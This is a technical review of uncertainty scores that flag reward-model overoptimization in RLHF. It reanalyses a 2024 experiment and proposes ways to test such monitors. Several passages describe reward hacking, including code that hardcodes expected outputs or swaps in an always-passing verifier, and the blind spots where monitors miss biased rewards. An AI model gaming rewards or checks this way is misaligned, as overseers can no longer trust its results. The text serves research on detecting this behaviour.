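The researchers first trained a gold model on the human labels. They started from LLaMA-13B for TL;DR and from Vicuna-13B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on chatbot conversations, for Anthropic HH. (The main text of the NeurIPS version names LLaMA-13B for both, but its appendix and the preprint name Vicuna-13B for Anthropic HH.) They then used the gold model to relabel the same comparisons. For each pair, they drew the preferred response at random with the Bradley–Terry probability implied by the gold rewards, and they deliberately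 mislabelled 30 per cent of pairs. They trained a proxy reward model based on LLaMA-7B on these labels.

The proxy's validation accuracy was 0.69 on Anthropic HH and 0.76 on TL;DR. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the description of the labels, because if 30 per cent of the validation labels were reversed, even a perfect model would agree with only about 70 per cent of them. The validation labels may have been left unchanged, or "mislabelling" may have meant giving 30 per cent of pairs a random label, which reverses only half of those. Anyone who repeats the experiment has to choose an interpretation, which affects how noisy the proxy's training data are.

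Zhang and colleagues trained the policy, also a LLaMA-7B, against the proxy with PPO for 1,500 steps of 64 responses each, with the KL penalty coefficient set to zero. They saved the policy's responses every 10 steps and afterwards computed the gold reward, the proxy reward and several uncertainty estimates for each response. The uncertainty estimates did not affect training in these runs.

They compared the score with three alternatives:

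- an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward models;
- an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models based on OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA, which together are roughly as large as the single proxy;
- a Gaussian process on the proxy's last-layer embeddings, built from 2,000 randomly chosen training points.

### How closely each estimate followed the gap

The preprint shows the results only as curves. The NeurIPS version, *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, adds the Pearson correlation between each uncertainty estimate and the difference between gold and proxy reward. A correlation of 1 means that the two, plotted against each other, form a rising straight line.

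| Uncertainty estimate | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-interval score | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Three 7B reward models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Three 3B reward models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

On Anthropic HH, the score and the 7B ensemble did about equally well. On TL;DR the score did better, but part of its lead may come from a difference in units. The NeurIPS version defines ensemble uncertainty as the variance of the members' rewards, whereas the confidence-interval score is on the scale of a standard deviation. If the ensemble's standard deviation were exactly proportional to the gap, its variance would be proportional to the square of the gap. For gaps spread evenly from zero upwards, the correlation between the variance and the gap would be 0.97 instead of 1. Taking the square root of the variance before computing the correlation would make the comparison fairer.

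The NeurIPS version also repeats the experiment with a policy and a proxy of 3 billion parameters and the same gold models. The score again rose with the gap on both data sets, but the paper gives no correlations for these runs.

It also doesn't explain what a single data point is. Each one is almost certainly an average over the responses saved at one step, because correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 seem too high for individual responses. Suppose each response's reward had a normally distributed error whose standard deviation was exactly proportional to its uncertainty score, which is the best any such score could do. Chance would still determine the size of each error, so the correlation between the score and the size of individual errors couldn't exceed $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. Averages that both rise during a run can correlate strongly even if the score can't tell good responses from bad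 ones within a batch.

### Why the small ensemble failed on TL;DR

On TL;DR, the disagreement between the 3B models tended to fall as the gap grew. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models of this size can't capture the preferences well. In the NeurIPS version, they also tested an ensemble of five to check whether three members were too few. Disagreement on TL;DR still didn't rise steadily with the gap, and they conclude that the size of the reward models may matter more than their number.

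Another explanation is that the 3B ensemble's disagreement measured uncertainty among the small models, not error in the 7B proxy. The policy trained against the proxy, so it learned to exploit the proxy's errors. Suppose it discovers a phrase that the proxy overrates by 3, while all three small models reward it accurately. The gap is 3, but the ensemble's disagreement is zero because the small models don't share the proxy's error. The confidence-interval score has an advantage in this comparison because it comes from the proxy itself.

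The paper doesn't specify whether the proxy was a member of the 7B ensemble. If it was, the ensemble could have the same advantage. When one member overrates a response by 3 and the other two are accurate, the standard deviation of their scores is 1.7, and it grows in proportion to the error.

The repeat with a 3B policy could help distinguish between these explanations, because the proxy and the ensemble members in those runs have the same size and pretraining. If the ensemble's disagreement followed the gap there, the mismatch between models would be the more likely cause of the failure. The NeurIPS version plots the 3B ensemble for these runs but discusses only the confidence-interval score.

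The result is evidence against using a small ensemble of separate models to monitor a larger reward model in order to save memory. It doesn't show that small ensembles are bad at flagging errors in general.

### The Gaussian process and the two versions of the preprint

The first version of the preprint presents the Gaussian process as a second method that, like the confidence-interval score, needs little compute. It reports that both uncertainties rose with the gap on both data sets, but argues for the confidence-interval score because the Gaussian process levelled off after about 500 steps on TL;DR. The later version moves the Gaussian process to an appendix and gives a different reason for choosing the confidence-interval score. Between steps 100 and 500 on TL;DR, the Gaussian process's uncertainty rose considerably while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed, whereas the confidence-interval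 score didn't rise.

Both complaints are about the same curve, which rose before the gap opened and then levelled off. Unlike the confidence-interval score, which has no upper limit, the variance under the distance-based kernel in the paper's appendix can't exceed the prior variance. It is already close to that limit once the policy's embeddings are far from all the training points, so the curve flattens.

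Using only 2,000 points probably pushed scores closer to the ceiling. On Anthropic HH, that is about 1 per cent of the responses in the reward model's training data. A response could have many near neighbours in the full data and none in the sample. The confidence-interval score used all the data, so the experiment doesn't compare the two methods on equal terms.

Zhang and colleagues argue that uncertainty should be small between steps 100 and 500 because the proxy was accurate. But an interval can be wide even when the error is small. For someone using the score as an alarm, the early rise in uncertainty could be a false alarm, since the proxy was still accurate, or a useful warning, since the gold reward later fell.

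Even so, this stretch of training is some of the best evidence for the confidence-interval score. The rise in the Gaussian process's uncertainty implies that the embeddings were moving away from the sampled training points. If the confidence-interval score measured only how far the policy had moved, it should have risen too. Instead, it stayed low while the proxy was accurate and rose once the proxy became inaccurate. A linear method can do this because it gives little weight to movement along directions that the training data covers well.

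This is a single episode on one data set, though. Zhang and colleagues preferred the confidence-interval score partly because of these curves, so the curves aren't an independent test of that preference. Applying both methods to a new run, with their settings fixed in advance, would be more convincing.

### Training without a KL penalty

Setting the KL penalty to zero follows earlier work on ensembles and, according to the NeurIPS version, was meant to provoke the most severe overoptimization. It also lets the policy move extremely far from its starting point. The KL divergence axis in the paper's reward plots runs to 200, whereas choosing the best of 60,000 samples, the most extreme selection that Gao and colleagues tested, produces a divergence of only about 10.

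Under these conditions, it is easy to detect errors with a score that measures distance from the training data, because the policy's responses become very unlike the preference data at the same time as the proxy's errors become large. With a penalty, the responses stay closer to those of the starting model, so the score has less room to rise. The gap between proxy and true reward can still grow, as it did in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. The 2024 experiment doesn't show whether the score would have risen in such a run.

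Zhang and colleagues did use a penalty when they trained policies on real human preferences, with a coefficient of 0.05 and half the learning rate. They judged those policies by how often people and GPT-4 preferred their responses. They had no gold model there, so they couldn't check whether the score followed the gap under more ordinary training.

The experiment also lacks simple baselines. The paper doesn't report how well the gap correlates with the KL divergence, the average response length or the proxy reward itself, all of which are easy to record and may rise during a run like this one. If the KL divergence also correlated with the gap at 0.98, the embedding matrix would add little to a monitor that already tracks divergence, although the flat stretch on TL;DR suggests that the score does add something.

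### From a correlation to an alarm

Neither version of the paper proposes a threshold for the score or reports how often an alarm based on it would be wrong. The first version of the preprint rescales every method's uncertainty to between 0 and 1 so that the curves fit on one plot. This doesn't affect the correlations, but it hides how much the score changed. A rise from 0.100 to 0.101 looks the same as a rise from 0.1 to 10, although the smaller rise would be useless as an alarm if normal batches varied by more than 0.001.

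Even if the score correlated perfectly with the gap, we couldn't use it alone to decide when to stop training. The true reward equals the proxy reward minus the gap, so it falls only when the gap grows faster than the proxy reward. Suppose the proxy reward rises by 0.10 over 100 steps. The true reward rises by 0.06 if the gap grows by 0.04, but falls by 0.02 if the gap grows by 0.12. The score rises in both cases. To tell them apart, we have to convert the score into units of reward, which again requires responses whose true reward is known.

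The gap itself also depends on the scales of the two reward models. The first version of the preprint defines it as the absolute difference $|r^*-\hat r|$, and the paper doesn't mention putting the two rewards on a common scale, as Gao and colleagues did. The deliberate label noise makes this more than a formality. If two responses differ by 3 in gold reward, the gold model prefers the better one 95 per cent of the time. After reversing 30 per cent of labels, the better one wins only 68 per cent of comparisons. A proxy that fits these labels perfectly assigns a difference of 0.76:

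$$\log\frac{0.3+0.4\,\sigma(3)}{0.7-0.4\,\sigma(3)}\approx0.76 .$$

The two models then agree on which response is better but differ by more than 2 on how much better it is. In the actual runs, the gold reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising, so overoptimization did occur. But part of the measured gap may come from a difference in the models' scales, so a high correlation with the gap does not necessarily mean a high correlation with the proxy's mistakes.

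### A gold model from the same family

Every model in the experiment is a LLaMA model or a reproduction of one. The gold model has less than twice as many parameters as the 7B proxy, whereas the gold model of Gao and colleagues was between 2 and 2,000 times as large as its proxies. Models with similar pretraining tend to make similar errors. If the gold and proxy models both overrate confident but false answers, the measured gap for those answers will be small, and a low uncertainty score will count as a success. The experiment therefore tests whether the uncertainty score finds errors that show up when the proxy is compared with a somewhat larger, similar model.

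The NeurIPS version lists experiments with models of around 70 billion parameters as a useful next step. Larger models have longer embeddings, which leave more directions that the comparisons don't cover, but their embeddings are also usually better, which may make the true reward closer to linear. These two differences could have opposite effects on the score. The repeat with 3B models adds evidence only about smaller models.

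### Later studies

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no independent rerun of this detection test. One reason may be that the code wasn't supplied with the submission. According to the NeurIPS version, it would be released upon acceptance. Studies that might have included the score had other aims. *RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning, and the fourteen uncertainty methods that Pan and colleagues list as baselines don't include the score.

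The nearest thing to a replication is *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026). It tests a new method against AdvPO, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on the score, as a baseline. The experiments cover TL;DR and the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaFarm, with newer Pythia and Qwen2.5 models and gold reward models as judges. Ono and colleagues report that their method has the highest win rate in most settings. This comparison evaluates the trained policies, so AdvPO could do poorly because of its optimisation method even if the score followed the gap perfectly.

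Ono and colleagues also raise the practical objection that developers who download a reward model often don't have the preference data needed for the embedding matrix. This also limits replication, since researchers can't add the score to a public reward model unless the preference data is available.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) examines a related distance, which measures how far a response lies from the starting policy's responses in the internal representation of a specially trained reward model. The experiments cover 15 data sets and use Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 labels individual responses that exploit the reward, which is an advantage of the design. But the distance is centred on the starting policy instead of the preference data, and the representation is different, so the results can't confirm or refute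 those for the confidence-interval score.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) compares uncertainty with gold reward for individual responses. The study trained two reward models with different random seeds on comparisons labelled by a gold model, and used their disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. On responses from the starting policy, disagreement had almost no correlation with gold reward (−0.05). On responses from a model trained to produce high disagreement, the correlation was −0.70, so responses with greater disagreement tended to have lower gold reward. The first reward model gave similar rewards to both sets, so the difference doesn't simply come from one set having higher proxy rewards.

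*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* concludes that high disagreement is a useful sign of poor quality, but low disagreement is not very informative. The study used an ensemble and measured gold reward instead of the gap, so its numbers don't transfer directly, but the confidence-interval score could well behave the same way. If so, any reasonable uncertainty estimate would do well in the runs by Zhang and colleagues, which went far into the region of high uncertainty. A developer who wants to stop training early needs the score to work before the policy reaches that region.

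## Testing a score on one's own reward model

Developers who want to rely on the confidence-interval score have to test it on their own reward model, because the 2024 experiment covers only a few small models and extreme training conditions. The test compares the score with the reward gap on responses from a policy trained against that reward model. Several choices developers make before computing a correlation can determine the result.

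### Choosing a source of true reward

A gold model can grade thousands of responses at little cost. If it also labels the proxy's training data, as in Gao and colleagues' design, the proxy is only a stand-in for the reward model the developer plans to use. If we instead grade the real policy's responses with a larger reward model, the gap between the two models' scores is a disagreement between two estimates of the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) measures overoptimization as the gap between the optimized reward model's score and that of a held-out reference model. This gap does not reveal errors that both models share. Averaging several gold models helps only if they are built on different base models and trained on different data.

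Human ratings can catch errors that reward models share. But raters overlook mistakes they can't see, such as an invented citation, and the same survey notes that users tend to prefer long responses, a bias that reward models also pick up. Ratings are noisy too, which makes any score look worse than it is. The observed correlation between score and gap is the real one multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gap})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gap})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{rating noise})}}.$$

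If the two variances are equal, a true correlation of 0.40 appears as 0.28. Averaging four independent ratings per response raises the observed correlation to 0.36.

Some prompts have answers that a program can check, such as a number in a maths problem or code that must pass tests. Labels from these checks don't depend on anyone's taste, but they cover only correctness, and only on a narrow range of prompts. A policy can also fool the checker. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of reward hacking from eleven public data sets, including programs that hardcode the expected outputs and one that replaces the verification function with a check that always passes. The checker would record a high true reward for each of these programs.

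Language models can also act as judges. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks for AI agents. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on whether the agent had hacked the reward in 93.6 per cent of 1,258 runs. High agreement means the labels don't depend much on the choice of judge, but both judges could be wrong in the same way.

A reasonable compromise is to grade every response with a gold model from another family and have people rate a few hundred, chosen mostly from those with the highest proxy rewards. If the uncertainty score predicts the gap between the proxy reward and the gold model's reward, but not the gap between the proxy reward and the human ratings, it probably detects differences between reward models that don't matter to people.

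### Putting both rewards on one scale

Comparisons leave a reward model's offset for each prompt undetermined. For each prompt, we therefore average the model's rewards for several starting-policy responses and subtract that average from all its rewards for that prompt. The confidence-interval score should likewise be computed relative to the average embedding of those starting-policy responses, so that the score and the gap refer to the same change.

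The proxy and gold rewards are also in different units. Noisier labels shrink the differences between a reward model's outputs, as the label noise in the 2024 experiment must have done. The simplest correction is to divide each model's rewards by their standard deviation on the starting policy's responses. But this leaves a gap even when nothing unusual has happened. If the two rewards correlate at 0.7 on those responses, a response that scores 3 on the proxy has a gold reward of about 2.1 on average, a gap of 0.9. Multiplying the proxy reward by 0.7, the slope from regressing gold on proxy, removes this expected gap. The remaining gap measures only overrating beyond what was normal before training.

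Both versions are defensible, and a result that holds under only one is fragile. Either way, we have to fit the scale on the starting policy's responses and keep it for every later checkpoint, because refitting it each time would hide part of the growth in the gap.

Checkable answers are either right or wrong, so they need a different conversion. We can fit a logistic regression on the starting policy's responses to predict correctness from the proxy reward, and define the gap as the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer with a predicted 90 per cent chance of being right has a gap of 0.9.

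### Signed or absolute gap

The interval bounds the absolute gap, but policy training exploits only overestimates. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as high reward-model scores without real gains in quality. When the reward model underrates a response, the policy misses an opportunity, but the error doesn't raise the proxy reward. A test for a monitor should therefore use the signed gap.

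The score alone can't predict that sign, but together with the proxy reward it can. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and the proxy adds an independent normal error with variance $s^2$, which differs between responses. Then the expected gap, given the proxy reward, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r-r^*\mid \hat r]=\frac{s^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,\hat r .$$

With $\tau=1$ and a proxy reward of 2, the expected gap is 0.4 if $s=0.5$ and 1.6 if $s=2$. With a proxy reward of $-2$ and $s=2$, the expected gap is $-1.6$. Wide intervals are therefore associated with overestimates among highly rewarded responses and underestimates among poorly rewarded ones.

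On the starting policy's responses, the two effects roughly cancel, so even a perfect score may have no correlation with the signed gap. Later in training, most rewards are high, and the signed and absolute gaps become nearly the same. The absolute gap is worth reporting as well, because the derived result is about the absolute gap.

### Which responses to score

The test needs individual responses from several checkpoints, saved with their proxy reward, true reward and uncertainty score. The checkpoints should include the starting policy and several points before the true reward peaks, because a score that works only after the peak is too late to be useful. Using the same held-out prompts at every checkpoint helps. With 500 prompts per checkpoint, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.045, so a real correlation of 0.1 is just distinguishable from zero. Ten checkpoints require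 only 5,000 gradings.

Testing the score on several responses per prompt is useful if it will also help to choose between answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies this use by subtracting a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each reward in best-of-$n$ sampling. An estimate that is the same for all the candidates doesn't change the choice, however well it tracks the average gap during training.

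The training run should use the KL penalty, learning rate and length planned for the real policy. An additional run without the KL penalty can only show how the score reacts to severe overoptimization.

### Why pooling checkpoints misleads

Suppose we score four responses at each of three checkpoints. Each response's score is 0.05 above or below the checkpoint's average score, and its gap is 0.3 above or below the checkpoint's average gap. Each of the four responses has a different combination of the two.

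| Checkpoint | Scores | Gaps | Correlation within checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 or 0.25 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 or 0.45 | 1.2 or 1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.55 or 0.65 | 2.7 or 3.3 | 0 |

Within each checkpoint, responses with higher scores are no more likely to have larger gaps. Yet the correlation across all twelve responses is 0.91, because both the score and the gap rise from one checkpoint to the next. Correlating only the average score and average gap at each of the three checkpoints gives 0.99, about as high as the correlations from the 2024 experiment.

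Such a score can show when overoptimization starts, because its average rises when the average gap does, but it cannot identify which responses are bad. Removing the half of checkpoint 3's responses with the highest scores would leave the average gap at exactly 3.0.

Pooling different kinds of data can also misstate how well a detector works. Quan and colleagues tested how well six language models detected reward hacking in transcripts. They measured how well each model ranked hacked responses above clean ones, both on the pooled data and as an average over the separate sources. They warn that a detector can raise its pooled figure by separating easy hacked examples in one source from easy clean examples in another. For Qwen 3.5 Flash, the pooled figure was 0.962 and the average over sources was 0.943. For GPT-5 Nano, the pooled figure was lower than the average, at 0.817 against 0.857, so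 pooling can also understate a detector's ability.

The remedy is to compare only within matched groups. *BAITBENCH* compared hacking runs with non-hacking runs only when they had the same agent model, task family, data set size and prompt condition. It then tested whether agents that hacked had marked more of their logged experiments as worth keeping. For a reward model, the matched groups are responses from the same checkpoint and, where there are enough, to the same prompt.

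### Measures to report

*Rank correlation within checkpoints* (Spearman's) is the correlation between the ranks of the scores and the ranks of the gaps among responses from one checkpoint. Multiplying the score by $b$ or squaring it doesn't change the result, so a standard deviation and its variance give the same value. We report the value for every checkpoint because an average could hide that a score works only late in the run.

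The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen response with a large overestimate has a higher score than a randomly chosen response without one. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Before looking at the results, we have to decide what counts as large, for example a gap of more than one standard deviation. In the twelve-response example, if a gap above 3 counts as large, the pooled AUC is 0.90, but the AUC within checkpoint 3 is 0.5.

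Unlike these two measures, an alarm depends on a threshold. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of responses without a large overestimate that the alarm flags. We can set the threshold so that the alarm flags, say, 5 per cent of such responses from the starting policy, and then keep that threshold for the whole run. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would flag every response at checkpoint 3, including the two whose gap is below 3, so the false-alarm rate is 100 per cent at that checkpoint but 20 per cent over all twelve responses. In tests by Quan and colleagues, a single threshold shared across models gave false-alarm rates from 2.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3 per cent for GPT-5 Nano.

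An alarm's usefulness depends on how common overestimates are. If it catches 80 per cent of them and has a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, then 89 per cent of flagged responses are real overestimates when half of all responses are overrated, but only 30 per cent are when one in twenty is. F1, a common summary of precision and detection rate, falls from 0.84 to 0.43 between these two cases, so a value measured on a balanced test set doesn't carry over to a training run with fewer overestimates. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) scores detectors against human annotations with a version of F1, so its figures hold only for a similar mix of hacked and clean code.

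*Interval coverage* is the share of responses whose true reward lies inside the interval. It depends on $b$ and on the common scale, and we should report it with the average width, because a wide enough interval always contains the true reward. Pessimistic training assumes that the true reward is rarely below the lower bound, so coverage by that bound alone matters most there. If coverage fell from 95 per cent at the start to 60 per cent at a later checkpoint, errors would have grown faster than the intervals, even if the score still ranked responses well. *RewardUQ* measures accuracy and calibration on fixed response pairs, so its metrics can't detect such a fall.

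*Lead time* is the number of training steps between the alarm and the peak of the gold reward. If the average score crosses its threshold at step 400 and the gold reward peaks at step 550, the lead time is 150 steps. A negative value means the alarm came after the peak. Checkpoint averages fluctuate, so the alarm might require the score to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row. If the gold reward levels off without a clear peak, as in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, we can replace the peak with the first step at which a fixed share of the proxy's gain, such as a quarter, has no matching gain in gold reward.

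Besides the lead time, we need the share of healthy runs in which the alarm goes off, because an alarm that always goes off at the first step has the longest possible lead time. Measuring both takes several training runs, since each run supplies one lead time or one false alarm. Few published results meet this standard. *InfoRM* (2024) trains a reward model with a compressed internal representation and uses an index of how far clusters of the policy's responses lie from those of the starting policy. On one data set, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700. The paper calls the detection timely but lists some delay among its limitations and gives no lead time.

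All these figures need error bars that account for the relationship between responses to the same prompt. If each prompt contributes ten responses, we should resample whole prompts instead of single responses. *BAITBENCH* resampled whole data set instances 10,000 times and reported an AUC of 0.759 with a wide interval, from 0.672 to 0.836.

### Baselines that cost nothing

The score is worth adding only if it predicts the gap better than training step, KL divergence, response length and proxy reward do, or improves the prediction when combined with them. In the twelve-response example, the checkpoint number alone has a pooled correlation of 0.95 with the gap, compared with 0.91 for the score.

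Almost any quantity that drifts during training would pass a pooled test. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such quantity inside the policy. Energy loss is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers entering the policy's final layer, minus the same sum for the numbers leaving it, averaged over the response. It rose gradually during reinforcement learning in every model they tested, so it would correlate with any gap that also grows, even if it were unrelated to the errors. Miao and colleagues also compared responses from the same trained policy and found a larger increase in hacked responses than in normal ones.

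The training step can't rank responses from the same checkpoint, because it is the same for all of them, but the other baselines can. The per-response version of the KL divergence is $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$, which the trainer already computes if it applies a KL penalty. Length is likely to be the hardest baseline to beat, because padding is a common form of overoptimization.

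To see what the score adds, we can correlate it with the gap after removing the part of each that length explains. Suppose that within a checkpoint the score correlates with the gap at 0.40 and with length at 0.70, while length correlates with the gap at 0.50. The partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.40-0.70\times0.50}{\sqrt{(1-0.70^2)(1-0.50^2)}}\approx0.08,$$

so almost all of the score's apparent success comes from length. Developers could get the same warning by counting tokens.

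### Distance from the starting policy's responses

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, a 2025 successor to *InfoRM*, tests a related score on individual responses. Its experiments include Qwen 2.5 as well as the Llama and Mistral models mentioned earlier.

The reward model squeezes each prompt and response into a short vector $s$, typically of 128 numbers, and computes the reward from that vector alone. Besides the usual loss on comparisons, training penalizes the information that $s$ carries about the text. The model therefore has an incentive to keep only what helps to predict preferences. The method then takes the starting policy's responses, computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their vectors, and measures how far a new response lies from them by the Mahalanobis distance

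$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)} .$$

If the starting policy's vectors are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each response a p-value. The warning sign for a batch is a high share of responses with p-values below 0.01. With 128 dimensions, $D$ is about 11.3 for an ordinary response and the cutoff is about 13.0, so the test flags a response that is only about 15 per cent farther out than usual.

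GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was badly repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution or strayed from the question. On all 15 data sets and with all four models, hacked responses had much larger distances than normal ones from the same trained policy. Unlike a correlation between averages, this comparison doesn't depend on both quantities rising over time. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and rose sharply later. On the one model and data set where the paper compares measures, Euclidean and cosine distance didn't separate hacked responses from normal ones, so rescaling by the covariance matters.

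The paper shows this separation in plots but gives no AUC, detection rate or measured false-alarm rate. The nominal false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, but the method discards outlying responses from the starting policy to make the remaining vectors look normally distributed. If it estimates $\Sigma$ from the remaining vectors, it will underestimate the spread and flag more than 1 per cent of ordinary responses. The method also applies a transformation that makes hacked responses easier to distinguish. To know the actual false-alarm rate, a developer would have to measure it on fresh responses from the starting policy.

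Miao and colleagues, from the same group, report the closest thing to a detection figure. Two annotators checked 200 responses from AlpacaFarm and agreed with GPT-4's labels 97.5 per cent of the time. On 200 summaries from TL;DR, they agreed with labels from the compressed representation 95 per cent of the time. These numbers are encouraging but hard to interpret without the share of hacked responses. If only one summary in twenty was hacked, a detector that never flagged anything would also have reached 95 per cent.

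GPT-4's criteria also limit what the result covers. They include repetition, needless refusals and irrelevant text, which are easy to see and change the style of a response a lot, but not confident false claims, which can look much like good answers. The paper doesn't compare the distance with response length, although length might identify many of the repetitive responses.

The distance has almost the same formula as the confidence-interval score, but it measures how unusual a response is for the starting policy. The confidence-interval score, which is built from the difference matrix $H$, measures how well the comparisons determine the response's reward. Unlike that score, the distance doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate, because $\Sigma$ is an average.

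The distance and the score can even rank responses in opposite orders. In the earlier two-dimensional data set, responses within a pair differ only in the first coordinate, which is 1 or 2, while the second is 1 for half of the prompts and 5 for the rest. If the starting policy's responses have the same distribution, their mean is $(1.5,3)$ and their variances are 0.25 and 4. The distance is then 5.1 for the response at $(4,1)$ and 1.4 for the one at $(2,5)$, while their scores under $H$, with the reference at $(2,1)$, are 0.20 and 4.0. The distance is large for the response at $(4,1)$ because the starting policy rarely writes anything like it, even though the comparisons determine the weight of the first coordinate well. It is small for the response at $(2,5)$, even though that response's reward depends on the weight of the second coordinate, which no comparison tested.

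*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* argues that penalizing the distance is equivalent to pessimism about the reward head. The proof assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent, and so replaces the matrix of differences with twice the matrix of single responses. But both responses answer the same prompt, so their vectors share whatever depends on the prompt. The replacement therefore fails in the same directions where the example above goes wrong.

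The 2025 paper found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's embeddings didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses, and it concludes that its method works only in the compressed representation. *InfoRM* had already reported a weak relationship for other reward models. Because the confidence-interval score relies on ordinary embeddings, the 2025 finding makes a within-checkpoint test more important. It doesn't refute the score, because the evidence is a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, and it shows distance from the starting policy rather than uncertainty about the head.

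The Mahalanobis distance is another good baseline. For an ordinary reward model, we can compute it from the embeddings of the starting policy's responses, without preference data. With 4,096-dimensional embeddings, however, inverting the covariance matrix requires either a regulariser or more than 4,096 responses. Estimating the matrix reliably takes several times that many responses.

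## When the score stays low although the reward is wrong

The confidence-interval score measures how far the reward could be off because annotators made only a limited number of comparisons. A reward can also be wrong because annotators systematically favour something they shouldn't, or because the embedding has lost a distinction that matters. These errors don't raise the score, even when they are large.

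### What the interval leaves out

Let $\bar\phi$ be the head that training would reach with unlimited comparisons from the same annotators, and $\phi^*$ the head it would reach with unlimited comparisons from unbiased ones. The reward gap for a response with embedding $e$ is then

$$\hat r-r^* = e^\top(\hat\phi-\bar\phi)+e^\top(\bar\phi-\phi^*)+(e^\top\phi^*-r^*).$$

The first term comes from limited data, the second from bias in the labels, and the third from any part of the reward that no head can express with this embedding. The score bounds only the first term, which shrinks with more comparisons while the other two stay the same.

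Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) raise part of this objection in a revision of *Helping or Herding?* that discusses Zhang and colleagues. They point out that a calculated uncertainty set accounts for uncertainty from the finite sample of preference pairs but not from the pretrained representation.

### Flaws that the labels reward

Suppose annotators favour longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing, and this bias adds 0.5 to the apparent reward for every 100 words. An answer with 400 words of padding is then overrated by 2. If 10,000 training pairs differ in length by 100 words, the padded answer's uncertainty score relative to a concise one is $4/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.04$, with $b=1$. Four times as many comparisons would halve the score to 0.02, but the answer would still be overrated by 2. The score is therefore lowest for the biases that annotators had the most opportunities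 to express.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are often more informative, so part of the correlation between reward and length is justified. Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Each model scored a wrong answer to a school maths problem against a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded to 477 words. An older model favoured the padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalized verbosity and sometimes rated a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one.

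The same study found a bias towards overconfidence in all five models. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered their accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average, and they scored wrong answers higher when the answers weren't hedged. A policy trained on such rewards would learn to state its guesses as facts. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by removing one direction from the last-layer embedding. This has the same effect on the reward as setting the head's weight along that direction to zero, so much of the bias came from a wrong weight in the head. Three of the five are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which were trained on 26 million preference pairs, so a shortage of data is an unlikely cause.

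AI-generated labels can introduce biases too. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma labelled responses guided by a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. The reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

Other researchers have deliberately planted such a bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds a sycophantic phrase to part of a preference data set, which makes a standard Bradley–Terry reward model less reliable. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), training on data with a spurious sycophantic prefix lowers a standard reward model's performance by 11.4 points on test data similar to its training data and by 5.8 points on other data.

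This design would test the confidence-interval score well. As the phrase appears in more pairs, the score along its direction should fall roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, while the reward model increasingly overrates flattering responses. The score and the gap would then be negatively correlated. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of the score on known biases, planted or natural.

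### Good and bad responses with the same embedding

Suppose someone asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. One answer says 4 grams, which is correct, and another says 40. If the reward model computes the same embedding for both answers, they get the same reward and the same uncertainty score with any head. If their true rewards are 3 and $-5$, at least one of the two reward estimates is wrong by 4 or more.

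Comparing the two answers a thousand times adds nothing to the difference matrix $H$, because the difference between their embeddings is zero. But it adds 2,000 copies of the shared embedding to $M$, which lowers that embedding's score to at most $1/\sqrt{2{,}000}=0.022$. The version of the score that Zhang and colleagues tested would therefore indicate less uncertainty, even though the comparisons provide no information about which answer is better.

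In practice the two embeddings would probably differ slightly. If the difference has length 0.01 and $\lambda=0.01$, its score under $H$ is at most $0.01/\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, even though the true rewards differ by 8.

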